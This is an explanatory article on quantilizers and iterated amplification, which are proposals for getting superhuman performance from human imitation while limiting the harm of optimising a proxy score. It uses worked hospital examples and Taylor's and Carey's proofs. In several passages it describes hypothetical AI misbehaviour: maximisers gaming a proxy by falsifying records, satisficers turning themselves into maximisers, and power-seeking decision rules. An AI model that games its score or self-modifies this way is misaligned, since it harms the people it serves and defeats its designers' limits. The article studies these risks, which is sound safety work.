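# Quantilizers and iterated distillation and amplification: reaching superhuman performance from human imitation

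## Human imitators, predictors and the two schemes in outline

Quantilizers and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) are two AI safety proposals for reaching better-than-human performance with AI that starts by copying people. A quantilizer considers actions that a person might plausibly take and picks one at random from those with the best forecast results. IDA trains a model to predict the answers a person gives with the help of several copies of the model, then repeats the process with the improved model. Both address the same problem. AI that copies people closely is comparatively easy to trust but is unlikely to surpass them, while AI that pursues a numerical goal can surpass them by means its designers would never have accepted. Both proposals began as theoretical ideas. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than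 a buildable design, and OpenAI's researchers had tried amplification only on toy problems when they presented it to the public in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

### Imitators and predictors

An imitator is a model trained to produce the actions or answers a person would produce in the same situation. In *How common is imitation?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) observed that much ordinary machine learning already fits this description. His examples were object recognition systems, which copy the people who labelled the images, and translation systems, which copy human translators. Language models start out the same way, since the first stage of their training is predicting mostly human-written text.

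People facing the same situation do different things, so an imitator has to learn how likely each action is. The base distribution, written γ, gives the probability that the imitator, or the people it copies, would take each action. If 40 of 100 hospital managers would call in an extra nurse on a crowded evening, and one would turn ambulances away, then γ gives those actions probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01. A faithful imitator would therefore make the mistake of turning ambulances away 1% of the time, as the managers would.

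A predictor is a model trained to forecast something, such as how long patients will wait under a given staff rota. Its training penalises wrong forecasts but does not reward shorter waits. A model can also forecast a person's next action, so an imitator is in effect a predictor that forecasts what a person would do and then does it.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls such a system a "copycat" and takes its safety appeal seriously. A perfect copycat never does anything its user would not do, so it will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place. This simple argument rules out nearly all the catastrophic outcomes. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) defend a related view against six published arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction.

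Imitating humans also limits ability. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, imagines a language model that has learned from human writing and is prompted to continue as a good person describing how they would accomplish some task. A single sample is about as capable as a randomly chosen good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or solve problems in quantum chemistry, because hardly anyone does either. Prompting for an extremely capable person raises the output to roughly the top of the human range, but Jermyn notes that this also makes a bad outcome more likely.

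Exact copying also causes problems when a machine's abilities differ from a person's. Christiano gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can fail exactly as the human does, but it needs ten seconds to succeed. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time, because the human never succeeds that slowly. Yet the human wants the robot to stack the blocks, even if it does so slowly. Christiano concluded that maximising some score, such as a rater's judgment of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, was a sensible fallback and the only one that researchers really understood.

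### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

Scores bring a different problem because they can leave out harm. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten waiting times in its emergency department. The obvious way to score a plan is by how much it cuts the average recorded wait. This score is a proxy utility, written U, because it only approximates what people want. An action's hidden cost, written c, is the harm it does that U leaves out. For example, sending a patient with chest pain home early improves the average, but U does not count the heart attack that follows.

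Human organisations do this without AI. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals gamed a national six-hour target for emergency department stays in the three years after its introduction, which made their performance look better than it was. They also got better at gaming it the longer it stayed in place. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on that study, pointed out that the target was meant to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give every patient a six-hour wait.

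The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Even a score that is very accurate across the plans managers normally propose can fail badly once a machine uses it to choose a plan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every ten thousand plans drawn from γ is to falsify the arrival times, which lowers the recorded wait by 200 minutes and leaves the real wait unchanged. Averaged over all the plans managers might propose, this adds only 0.02 minutes of error to the score, so U would look excellent to anyone checking it against ordinary practice. But a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, would choose the falsified records every time it searched the same plans,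 provided no honest plan saved 200 minutes. The error would then be the full 200 minutes. A search that included plans managers would not think of might find something worse.

Optimisation pressure is how far a selection process moves behaviour away from γ and towards high U. Taking the first plan a manager suggests applies none. Taking the best of three applies a little and probably helps, because among ordinary plans a better score mostly reflects a better plan. Taking the best of ten million applies a lot, which makes the top score more likely to come from a plan that U misjudges. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives an example from outside medicine, in which users' reported satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, but an agent that maximises it could keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate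 users into giving high ratings.

### Two ways past the human level

Both schemes keep human behaviour as the starting point and add a source of extra ability.

A quantilizer still uses the score, but optimises it less strongly than a maximiser does. An imitator proposes actions, a predictor forecasts their results so that the agent can score them, and the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, q, of the imitator's proposals. In the hospital example, with ten thousand typical proposals and q set at 0.1, the agent keeps the top thousand and draws one. The plan to falsify records is among that thousand, so the quantilizer chooses it once in a thousand draws on average, compared with once in ten thousand for an imitator and every time for a maximiser. If U is a good measure, most of the other 999 plans resemble a manager's better ideas.

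The hoped-for superhuman ability therefore comes from selection. People occasionally do brilliant things, and a predictor that can identify those actions beforehand lets the agent do them routinely. *New paper*, the announcement of the idea by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. In one of its examples, a system is asked to reduce cancer rates. A plan that raised the rate of some other terminal illness might score well, because patients who die of that illness do not die of cancer. People would find such a plan bizarre, so its probability under γ is tiny and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to choose it. The same property limits the benefits, because a quantilizer is also unlikely to choose a wonderful action that people would practically never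 take.

Jermyn doubts that the exchange is worth much, because a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the imitator underneath it to the extent that it becomes more powerful. One reader replied that quantilizers are meant as an alternative to maximisers, not as a way to make imitators safer, so they should be compared with a system that would otherwise push U as high as it could. If so, Jermyn's point is still correct but matters less, at least for tasks where modest filtering is enough.

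In the basic form of IDA, a person receives a question, passes parts of it to several copies of the current model, and combines their replies. For example, a person asked which of two rotas to adopt might have one copy estimate the waits under each and another look for groups of patients who would fare worse, then weigh the replies. The model learns to predict the person's final answer directly, without a hand-written score, and in the next round the person works with better assistants. OpenAI gives the example of securing a large computer network, which no individual can oversee in full. A person can still split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between the two, and can judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

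Here the extra ability comes from combining the work of several copies of the model, so no single copy needs to do anything remarkable in the early rounds. If a person with several copies does better than one copy alone, the model can learn from something better than itself. Christiano and colleagues hope that after many rounds a single model will approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. They are encouraged that human organisations often outperform their individual members. The way the person divides questions and weighs the replies determines what counts as a good answer. This involves value judgments as well as facts, and the hope is that the model learns the values along with the skill.

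The contrast over scores is less sharp than this suggests. Christiano and colleagues trained their model by straightforward prediction, but they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a score from the assisted person's judgments and train the model to maximise it. That would reintroduce a proxy utility, which would be better informed than the average recorded wait but still subject to Goodhart's law.

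The two designs also rely mainly on different assumptions. A quantilizer depends heavily on γ, because ordinary human actions have to be reasonably safe, and good actions have to be common enough among them for a mild filter to find. IDA can start from quite unremarkable answers, but it depends more on the process that follows. Hard questions have to break into parts that a person can handle, and whatever made the first model trustworthy has to persist through repeated copying.

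### Origins

Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers in 2015 as a research fellow at MIRI. Her post that September linked quantilizing to a limit on expected harm, and her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, followed for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI conference in early 2016. In January 2016 she also wrote a short post presenting the idea as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. MIRI placed the work in an older line of thought about "satisficing", which means choosing an action that is good enough instead of the best one. A standard objection to satisficers is that building a maximiser and giving it the job is an effective way to get a good-enough result. Taylor's version may avoid this problem, because a quantilizer will seldom delegate to a maximiser if people seldom would.

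Christiano arrived at IDA from an earlier proposal for agents guided by human approval. In December 2014 he described an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent is only as good as its overseer's judgment, so later that month he proposed letting the overseer consult the agent while rating it, so that the two would improve together. *Against mimicry* applies the same idea to imitation. If people are poor at a task, they do it with the help of one AI system, and the next system is trained to imitate the pair. By 2018 Christiano was at OpenAI, where he, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first experiments under the name "iterated amplification".

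### Kinds of evidence

The strongest evidence for quantilizers is mathematical. The proofs show what follows from their assumptions, mainly that γ is safe enough and that the imitator reproduces it, but not whether any real system meets them. The case for IDA relies more on arguments about whether hard questions can be broken into easier ones and whether a copy of a well-meaning team is also well-meaning. Such arguments can reveal an overlooked assumption, but they cannot measure how often it fails.

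Experiments on small tasks with known answers can measure failure, but only within narrow limits. In the 2018 amplification experiments, a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the results are evidence about whether the training is stable and efficient. Christiano and colleagues stated that they had not tested whether people can break down interesting real-world problems. Studies in which people work on separate parts of a problem do test this, usually without training a model on the results.

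Experiments with language models give the most realistic evidence, because the imitators' faults are learned and the scores are wrong in ways that nobody designed. Researchers can test how far they can raise a score before the quality of the output falls, or whether a model improves by training on the work of several copies of itself. They can only measure these effects on tasks whose answers somebody can check, which excludes the tasks that motivated both proposals.

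## The quantilizer: definition and proven limits on harm

A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected proxy utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities proportional to γ. Taylor proved in 2015 that, in a single decision, this rule's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling an action from γ. She also proved that no other rule with the same limit has a higher expected proxy utility. Neither proof requires knowing the hidden cost.

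### Definition

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers who want to shorten emergency department waits propose one of four plans. Utility and cost are measured in the same arbitrary points, and U is each plan's score, based on a predictor's forecast of its results.

| Plan | Probability under γ | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the rota | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
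| Extra triage nurse | 0.09 | 5 | 0 |
| Redesigned patient flow | 0.0099 | 8 | 0 |
| Falsified arrival times | 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 |

The "top fraction q" is a share of the probability under γ, not of the number of plans. Falsifying the records, redesigning the patient flow and hiring the extra nurse have a combined probability of 0.10, so these three of the four plans make up the top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses only among them, dividing each probability by 0.1 to keep their relative frequencies. It hires the nurse 90% of the time, redesigns the patient flow 9.9% of the time and falsifies the records 0.1% of the time.

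For any set of actions, the quantilizer starts with the highest-scoring action and works down, adding up γ until the total reaches q. Each action a that fits wholly within that total gets probability γ(a)/q, and actions below the cutoff get zero. If an action would take the total past q, only the part of its γ that fits is counted and divided by q. Actions tied at the cutoff share that part in proportion to γ. With q at 0.5, for example, the three better plans use up 0.10, which leaves room for 0.40 of the rota changes' 0.90, so the quantilizer changes the rota with probability 0.40/0.5, or 80%.

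At q = 1 no action is excluded, and the quantilizer is an imitator. As q shrinks, the lower-scoring plans drop out one by one. Once q is 0.0001 or less, only the falsified times remain, and the quantilizer behaves as a maximiser restricted to actions to which γ gives some probability. At any q, it cannot choose a plan that no manager would ever propose, even if that plan scores higher.

In practice no one can list every possible action and its probability, but a system can approximate the rule by drawing many proposals from the imitator and choosing at random among the best-scoring fraction q of them. Small values of q take a lot of computation, because a system needs about 1/q draws to get even one action from the top fraction. At q = 0.000001, it would have to generate and score about a million proposals for each decision.

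The sampling version obeys the same limit as the exact rule, even with few draws. Suppose the system draws n actions from γ, keeps the best qn, and picks one of those at random. Each draw has probability γ(a) of being a particular action a. If it is a, the system picks that draw with probability at most 1/(qn). Summed over the n draws, the probability of choosing a is at most n × γ(a) × 1/(qn), which is γ(a)/q. A small sample only lowers proxy utility slightly, because the best tenth of twenty draws is on average a little worse than the best tenth of γ. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring draw, is the case where qn equals 1.

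### The limit on expected harm

The definition never gives an action more than γ(a)/q. Actions inside the top fraction get exactly that much, an action that straddles the line gets less, and the rest get nothing. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under γ. To turn this into a limit on harm, multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost, c(a), and add up over all the actions:

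Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from γ. Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only if c(a) is never negative, so the result covers harms omitted from U but not omitted benefits.

MIRI gives the limit on expected harm as 10 times that of relying on γ for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. A comment on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that this limit holds no matter how badly the designers specified the goal. The proof uses U only to rank the actions.

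However, the limit is relative to the harm expected under γ. A hundredfold increase may be acceptable when the original risk is negligible, but not when it is the ordinary risk of a surgical error. If γ comes from a trained imitator, the baseline is what the imitator would do, including its mistakes.

The result also depends on never taking actions to which γ gives zero probability. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restated Taylor's theorems with full proofs and showed that the guarantee fails completely if a strategy gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take. Such an action could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the demonstrators' average, so their good average behaviour puts no limit on the harm.

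### Why no other rule does better

Many cautious rules could keep expected harm within ten times the base level. For example, an agent could imitate people most of the time and maximise occasionally, or draw from the top half instead of the top tenth. Taylor's second proof shows that none of these rules gets more proxy utility than the quantilizer.

Her proof assumes that a strategy P satisfies the limit for every non-negative cost function, so its expected cost is never more than 1/q times the expected cost under γ. It follows that P cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Suppose it did so for some action a\*, and take the cost function that assigns a cost of 1/γ(a\*) to a\* and zero to every other action. The expected cost is 1 under γ. It is P(a\*)/γ(a\*) under P, which is more than 1/q. P therefore breaks the limit for this cost function, which contradicts the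 assumption that it satisfies the limit for all of them.

A ceiling of γ(a)/q on the probability of each action is therefore necessary, and the derivation above shows that it is also sufficient. To maximize expected U under these ceilings, give the highest-scoring action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other allocation gives probability to a lower-ranked action while leaving room under the ceiling of a higher-ranked one. Moving probability to the higher-ranked action would raise expected U, or leave it unchanged if the two actions tie. The ceilings of the top actions add up to 1 when their combined probability under γ reaches q, so this allocation is the q-quantilizer.

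Quantilizers are best only under that constraint, which requires protection against every cost function, including absurd ones. A designer who knows something about where the hidden cost lies can therefore do better. For a designer without that knowledge, *When to use quantilization* describes each value of q as giving the most proxy utility possible for its guaranteed limit on harm.

The requirement also explains why the agent must pick randomly. Carey points out that if the agent instead gives each action a mixed score, such as U plus a bonus for being common under γ, and takes the action with the highest total, it settles on a single action. Always taking an action that has probability 0.0001 under γ makes that action 10,000 times likelier. Where actions vary continuously, every individual action has probability zero, so there is no limit on the increase.

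This can work badly, as the four plans show. Let the mixed score be U plus a weight λ times the natural logarithm of γ, which penalises rare actions. The agent always falsifies the records if λ is below about 10.9, and always makes small changes to the rota if λ is above that. It never hires the nurse or redesigns the patient flow, which are the plans the hospital would want.

### Guarding against errors that are small on average

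Taylor also arrived at the same rule from Goodhart's law. Let V be the true utility of an action, which nobody can write down, and let U be an estimate of it. The designers know only that the estimate is accurate for ordinary behaviour, meaning that U and V differ by at most k when averaged over γ. They want a strategy that does as well as possible under the least favourable V consistent with this bound.

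Suppose an opponent sees the strategy and then chooses V to do the most damage. The opponent gains nothing by making actions better than they look, so V will equal U minus some non-negative hidden harm whose average under γ is at most k. Against a strategy P, the most damaging choice is to put all the harm on the action a whose probability under P is the largest multiple of its probability under γ. A harm of k/γ(a) on that action averages exactly k under γ and lowers P's expected value by k × P(a)/γ(a). The strategy's guaranteed expected value is therefore its expected U minus k times its largest ratio of P(a) to γ(a).

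If that largest ratio is 1/q, the optimality proof applies, and the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U available. Its guaranteed value is

expected U under Q − k/q.

The designers can then choose the q that maximises this guarantee. Taylor's version also lets the agent do nothing, which counts as zero, so the agent acts only if the best guarantee is positive. For a maximiser that always takes action a, the amount subtracted is k/γ(a), where γ(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. This can be very large for a rare action even when k is small.

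*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, states the result in terms of acceptable error. If the average error under γ is k and the designers can tolerate an expected overestimate of r, they should set q to k/r. For example, if k is 0.1 and r is 2, q should be 0.05. The survey compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a rotten one. A random apple is very probably fine, even though nobody has checked it, whereas a person who searches hard for the most extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones.

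### Choosing q

In the hospital example, falsifying the times has a hidden cost of 1,000 and a probability of 0.0001, so the average hidden cost under γ is 0.1. The next table gives the results for four values of q.

| Setting | Chance of falsifying times | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | Net expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitation) | 0.0001 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 5.39 | 1.00 | 4.39 |
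| q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.92 | 10.00 | −1.08 |
| q = 0.0001 (maximisation) | 1 | 100.00 | 1,000.00 | −900.00 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 adds 3.95 points of proxy utility and 0.90 points of hidden harm. This is worthwhile because the quantilizer mostly replaces a mediocre plan with a better one that is still fairly common. Lowering q to 0.01 adds another 3.53 points of proxy utility but 9.00 more points of hidden harm. The quantilizer then usually chooses the redesign instead of the nurse, which gains three points each time, but it also falsifies the records ten times as often. The best setting in this example is exactly 0.1. Below about 0.017, the quantilizer does worse than the managers it copies, and below about 0.012, it does worse than doing nothing.

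Expected U rises at every step down the table, so someone watching only the score would see steady improvement. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky for this reason. Designers can keep adjusting a parameter, and performance appears to improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The designers could have found the right setting without knowing which plan was dangerous, using only γ, U and the average hidden cost of 0.1. The guarantee of expected U minus k/q gives the same net values as the table because the example puts the whole cost on the top plan, where it does the most harm. If the same average cost had come from the rota changes, at about 0.11 points each time, a 0.1-quantilizer would have avoided it entirely and scored 5.39.

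The best q is very sensitive to k. If k were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best q would be 0.01, with a net value of 7.92. If k were 1, imitation would be best, with a net value of 0.44, and a 0.1-quantilizer would lose 4.61 points on average. *When to use quantilization* gives the general conditions. Imitation is best if U is nearly flat, because departing from γ gains little. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximise among the actions that γ allows. An intermediate q is best if some fairly common actions are substantially better than the average one.

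Estimating k is hard because most of the hidden cost may come from very rare actions. In the example, a careful audit of 1,000 of the managers' plans would have about a 90% chance of finding no falsified records. The auditors would then estimate the hidden cost at zero, which would seem to justify maximising. *Embedded Agency* raises the general questions of where a trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate its expected error. Taylor et al. (2016) think the main problem with quantilizers is finding a γ that is both safe and rich enough in good actions.

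### Why keep the highest-scoring actions?

If the most suspicious plans are at the very top, as in the example, the agent might do better to throw those away too and choose from between the 90th and 99th percentiles. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* proposes this, and also asks why the agent should pick randomly at all when it could always take the action at the 99th percentile.

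With the four plans, discarding the top 1% removes both the falsified times and the redesign. The agent then always hires the nurse and gets a net value of 5, compared with the quantilizer's 4.39. But it does better only because the hidden cost is on a plan that the cut removes. If the nurse plan carried the hidden cost instead, at about 1.11 points each time so that the average under γ was still 0.1, the agent with the cut would get 3.89, while the 0.1-quantilizer would still get 4.39. The agent with the cut would do worse because it puts all its probability on 9% of γ, which makes those actions about 11 times likelier instead of 10, and because it excludes the best-scoring plans.

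Cutting off the top makes sense under different assumptions. One reply to the question notes that it is sometimes the best strategy if the estimate gets worse quickly enough towards the top of the ranking. If the designers know the precise distribution of the errors, they can calculate a single best percentile and always take the action there, but small mistakes about that distribution can change the answer a lot. The reply also expresses some reservations about the worst-case assumption. That assumption is used because selecting for a high U also selects for errors that inflate U, and an imaginary opponent is a simple way to represent this. It is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows what the errors look like, but probably too pessimistic otherwise.

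### Satisficers and the temptation to build a maximiser

The usual objection to satisficers is that they may build a maximiser, because a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Taylor et al. give the example of a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well meet the target, and the rule does not require the system to look for a milder one.

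The post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* goes further, arguing that a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser pursuing the same goal yields at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer, since the satisficer will sometimes make a worse choice. Becoming a maximiser may also be much simpler than working out a complicated plan.

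A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser to meet its target. A contestant wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers nine and then, if she declines, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the ten, which raises her expected prize to nine.

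Another commenter objected that the problem comes from the definition, arguing that if the agent's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, it has no reason to want a tenth or to change itself. The post's author replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a capped utility function, and the two agreed that their dispute was mostly about words. A capped maximiser has its own problem, since it may keep counting its paperclips obsessively to make sure it has enough.

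A quantilizer has no threshold that building a maximiser would help it reach. Handing the job to a maximiser is one of the actions it ranks, so the 1/q limit applies. If one in a million of the hospital managers' plans would put a maximiser in charge of waiting times, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions. It would probably choose one about that often, because such plans would tend to score near the top. The limit would give much less protection if the quantilizer imitated programmers, who routinely write optimising software.

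Even if a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser, it won't necessarily build more quantilizers. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or creates another agent. If the people whose behaviour γ describes would normally give a new system some other decision rule, the quantilizer will often do so too.

Most of this reassurance depends on γ reflecting human habits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely whether or not a person would ever choose it. It lists these quantilizers, along with satisficers, among the decision rules that tend to seek power. The 1/q limit still applies, but it now allows up to 1/q times the expected harm of acting at random.

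## When the quantilizer guarantee fails

The 1/q limit applies to a single decision, and only if the effects missing from the score are harms. An agent running a hospital department makes thousands of decisions, and its score leaves out good effects as well as bad ones. When MIRI announced the idea of quantilizers, it acknowledged that they behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

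### Repeated decisions

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer chooses the emergency department's plan every week. It makes each choice at most 10 times more likely than under γ, but it can make a particular pair of choices 100 times more likely. Over T separate decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)^T. After ten weeks it can be ten billion, which is too large to protect against harms that depend on the whole sequence.

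Taylor considered an agent that plays two games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and gets that much utility, and γ makes all numbers equally likely. A 0.125-quantilizer that treats the games separately picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up only 1/64 of all pairs, so if they carry all the hidden harm, the agent causes 64 times the expected harm of naming numbers at random. If the agent instead ranks pairs by their total and quantilizes once, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These make up one-eighth of all pairs, so the expected harm is only 8 times that of naming numbers at random.

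The safer method scores lower, averaging about 1.67 in total compared with 1.88. But an agent that chose once from the top 1/64 of pairs would have the same 64-fold limit as the agent that treats the games separately, and would score very slightly more. Using a smaller q would therefore gain at least as much as choosing separately.

Quantilizing each decision separately is acceptable if the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its decisions. Each decision then contributes at most 1/q times its usual expected harm, so the total is also at most 1/q times the usual total, however many decisions there are.

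Taylor's stock-trading example shows why this assumption can be dangerous. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ gives each option a probability of one-half. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. A trading strategy could therefore write the source code of a hostile AI. Random trading would practically never do this, but no single trade in the strategy is more than twice as likely as under γ, so someone who assumed that harms add up would wrongly expect at most twice the usual harm.

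Taylor pointed out that a quantilizer that judged each trade separately would not produce it either. She suspected that quantilizing decisions one at a time is usually safe, and asked for an assumption about costs that would allow this while ruling out the hostile program.

Without such an assumption, the cautious option is to quantilize once over the whole course of action, which leaves the agent little room to improve on people. If an overall factor of 10 is spread evenly over 100 independent decisions, each choice can be only about 2.3% more likely than under γ. One reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that a hundred actions at the 99th percentile do not make a 99th-percentile plan, and soon lead outside the range of human behaviour. The reply adds that this may be unavoidable for a task like curing cancer, because designers who want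 the AI to do something unlikely cannot also restrict it to likely things.

Drawing and scoring entire plans is also impractical when the agent has to react to events. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes building the plan one step at a time while keeping the probabilities of the whole-plan quantilizer. In Taylor's two games, the agent would first draw a number between 0.5 and 1, favouring higher numbers because they leave a wider range for the second. It would then draw the second from the range that keeps the total at 1.5 or more, so after a 0.6 it would have to pick at least 0.9. The 8-fold limit still holds because the two steps together give every pair the same probability as before. For a long plan, however, the agent has to know at each step how likely every option is to end in a top-ranking plan. A reader of the post doubted that exact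 ways of splitting up plans like this are common.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, found a more tractable case in 2018, using finite Markov decision processes. In this standard model, the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, and the agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state. Each state gives a known reward. Kosoy assumed that each state also carries a fixed but unknown penalty, regardless of how the agent got there. The hidden cost is the sum of these penalties over time, discounted at the same rate as the rewards.

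What matters then is how much time the agent spends in each state compared with the people it copies. If the managers leave the department overcrowded 1% of the time and the agent does so 5% of the time, the ratio is 5, whether the agent has made ten decisions or ten thousand. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

expected reward − k × (largest ratio for any state),

where k is the most hidden cost that the human policy incurs on average. This is Taylor's worst-case guarantee for one decision, with time spent in states replacing the probabilities of actions. The agent can no longer just take a top fraction, because it cannot choose its time in each state freely. It may have to pass through a bad state to reach a good one. Kosoy proved that the best policy can depend on the current state alone if the discount is geometric, meaning that it shrinks future rewards by the same proportion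 at each step. She also showed that a computer can find the policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in this setting.

Kosoy's assumption fails in the trading example if the state includes only the share price and the number of shares. Adding the recorded file to the state would fix this, because human traders almost never reach a state that contains the hostile program. But the model would then have at least 2^1,000,000 states, too many for even a polynomial-time algorithm to be useful. The method also requires a complete description of how actions lead from state to state, and she left unknown environments to later work.

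### Hidden benefits

Carey studied what happens when the proxy utility U can omit benefits as well as harms, in a setting called the robust reward problem. An action's true performance is U plus an unstated reward I, which may be positive or negative. The agent's only information about I is that it averages at least −k over the actions of the people demonstrating the task. The demonstrators may therefore leave something out of the stated goal, but they have to show it in their actions. Carey looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance over every I that meets this condition.

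The answer depends on how good or bad the unstated part can be. In the table, b is the largest possible unstated benefit and L is the largest possible unstated loss.

| Limits on the unstated reward | Best guarantee comes from | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most b, no lower limit | A q-quantilizer, including imitation at q = 1 | Quantilizer's expected U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| At least −L, no upper limit | Imitation or maximisation | The larger of γ's expected U − k and the maximum U − L |
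| No limit in either direction | Imitation | γ's expected U − k |

When b is zero, the first row is Taylor's original guarantee. A positive b weakens the guarantee, since the demonstrators' average may look acceptable only because the benefits of some actions offset the harms of others. The proof uses each action's shortfall, b − I, which is the difference between the best possible unstated reward and the action's own. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most b + k under γ. The ordinary limit therefore applies to it, so the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (b + k)/q.

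The possibility of even a small unstated benefit can remove the quantilizer's advantage over imitation. In the hospital example with four plans, where k was 0.1, a 0.1-quantilizer guaranteed 4.39 points and imitation guaranteed 1.34. At q = 0.1, each point of possible unstated benefit lowers the quantilizer's guarantee by 9 points and does not change imitation's. Once b exceeds about 0.34 points, no quantilizer guarantees more than imitation does.

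When losses have a limit but benefits do not, a quantilizer is an awkward compromise between maximising and imitating. If it drops even one plan that people use, all the unstated benefit might belong to that plan, and every plan it keeps might carry the full loss L. It therefore guarantees only its expected U minus L. A maximiser guarantees more, because it also loses at most L but has a higher U. Imitation is better still if L is large, because an imitator uses the beneficial plan as often as people do.

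If the unstated reward has no limit in either direction, any departure from γ can be disastrous. Suppose the agent hires the nurse slightly more often than the managers do and changes the rota slightly less often. An enormous unstated harm from hiring the nurse and an unstated benefit from changing the rota could cancel out exactly in the managers' average but leave the agent with a net loss, which grows without limit as both effects grow.

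These are worst cases, and an agent without a guarantee may still do well. Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks gave mixed results that did not closely follow the theorems.

### Butterfly effects

Taylor worried that ordinary actions might already have very large good and bad effects. A manager who sends an email five minutes late changes when somebody leaves for work, which may cause a car crash or prevent one. People cannot foresee these effects, so the good and bad ones roughly cancel out, but a superintelligent predictor might be able to foresee them.

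Suppose one in ten versions of a routine email would lead to a crash that closes the road to the hospital, and another one in ten would prevent a similar crash. A closed road keeps patients away and so shortens the recorded wait, so a 0.1-quantilizer that could predict all this would send the harmful version nearly every time. The 1/q limit still holds, because managers send that version 10% of the time by accident. But an equal accidental benefit offsets the harm managers cause, and the quantilizer removes that benefit.

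This is the unlimited case in Carey's analysis, where only imitation has a guarantee. Carey thinks it is the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because an action's later effects can be astronomically good or bad. For narrower tasks, Carey thinks Taylor's assumption might be reasonable if a small improvement on human performance is enough, people have put everything important into either the stated goal or their demonstrations, and the system does not make large unseen benefits rarer.

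A less powerful predictor would also help. If it forecasts waiting times from staff numbers alone, it cannot identify the harmful email, so the butterfly effects stay random and continue to cancel out. The danger comes from combining a narrow score with a predictor that can forecast effects far beyond what the score measures. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice and whether designers could block such effects. She also suggested what MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain.

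### Quantilizers as maximisers with limited output

Another objection is that quantilizing amounts to limiting how much a maximiser can output, which is an older idea. A q-quantilizer should score about as well as a maximiser whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 7 bits when q is one in a hundred and 20 bits when q is one in a million.

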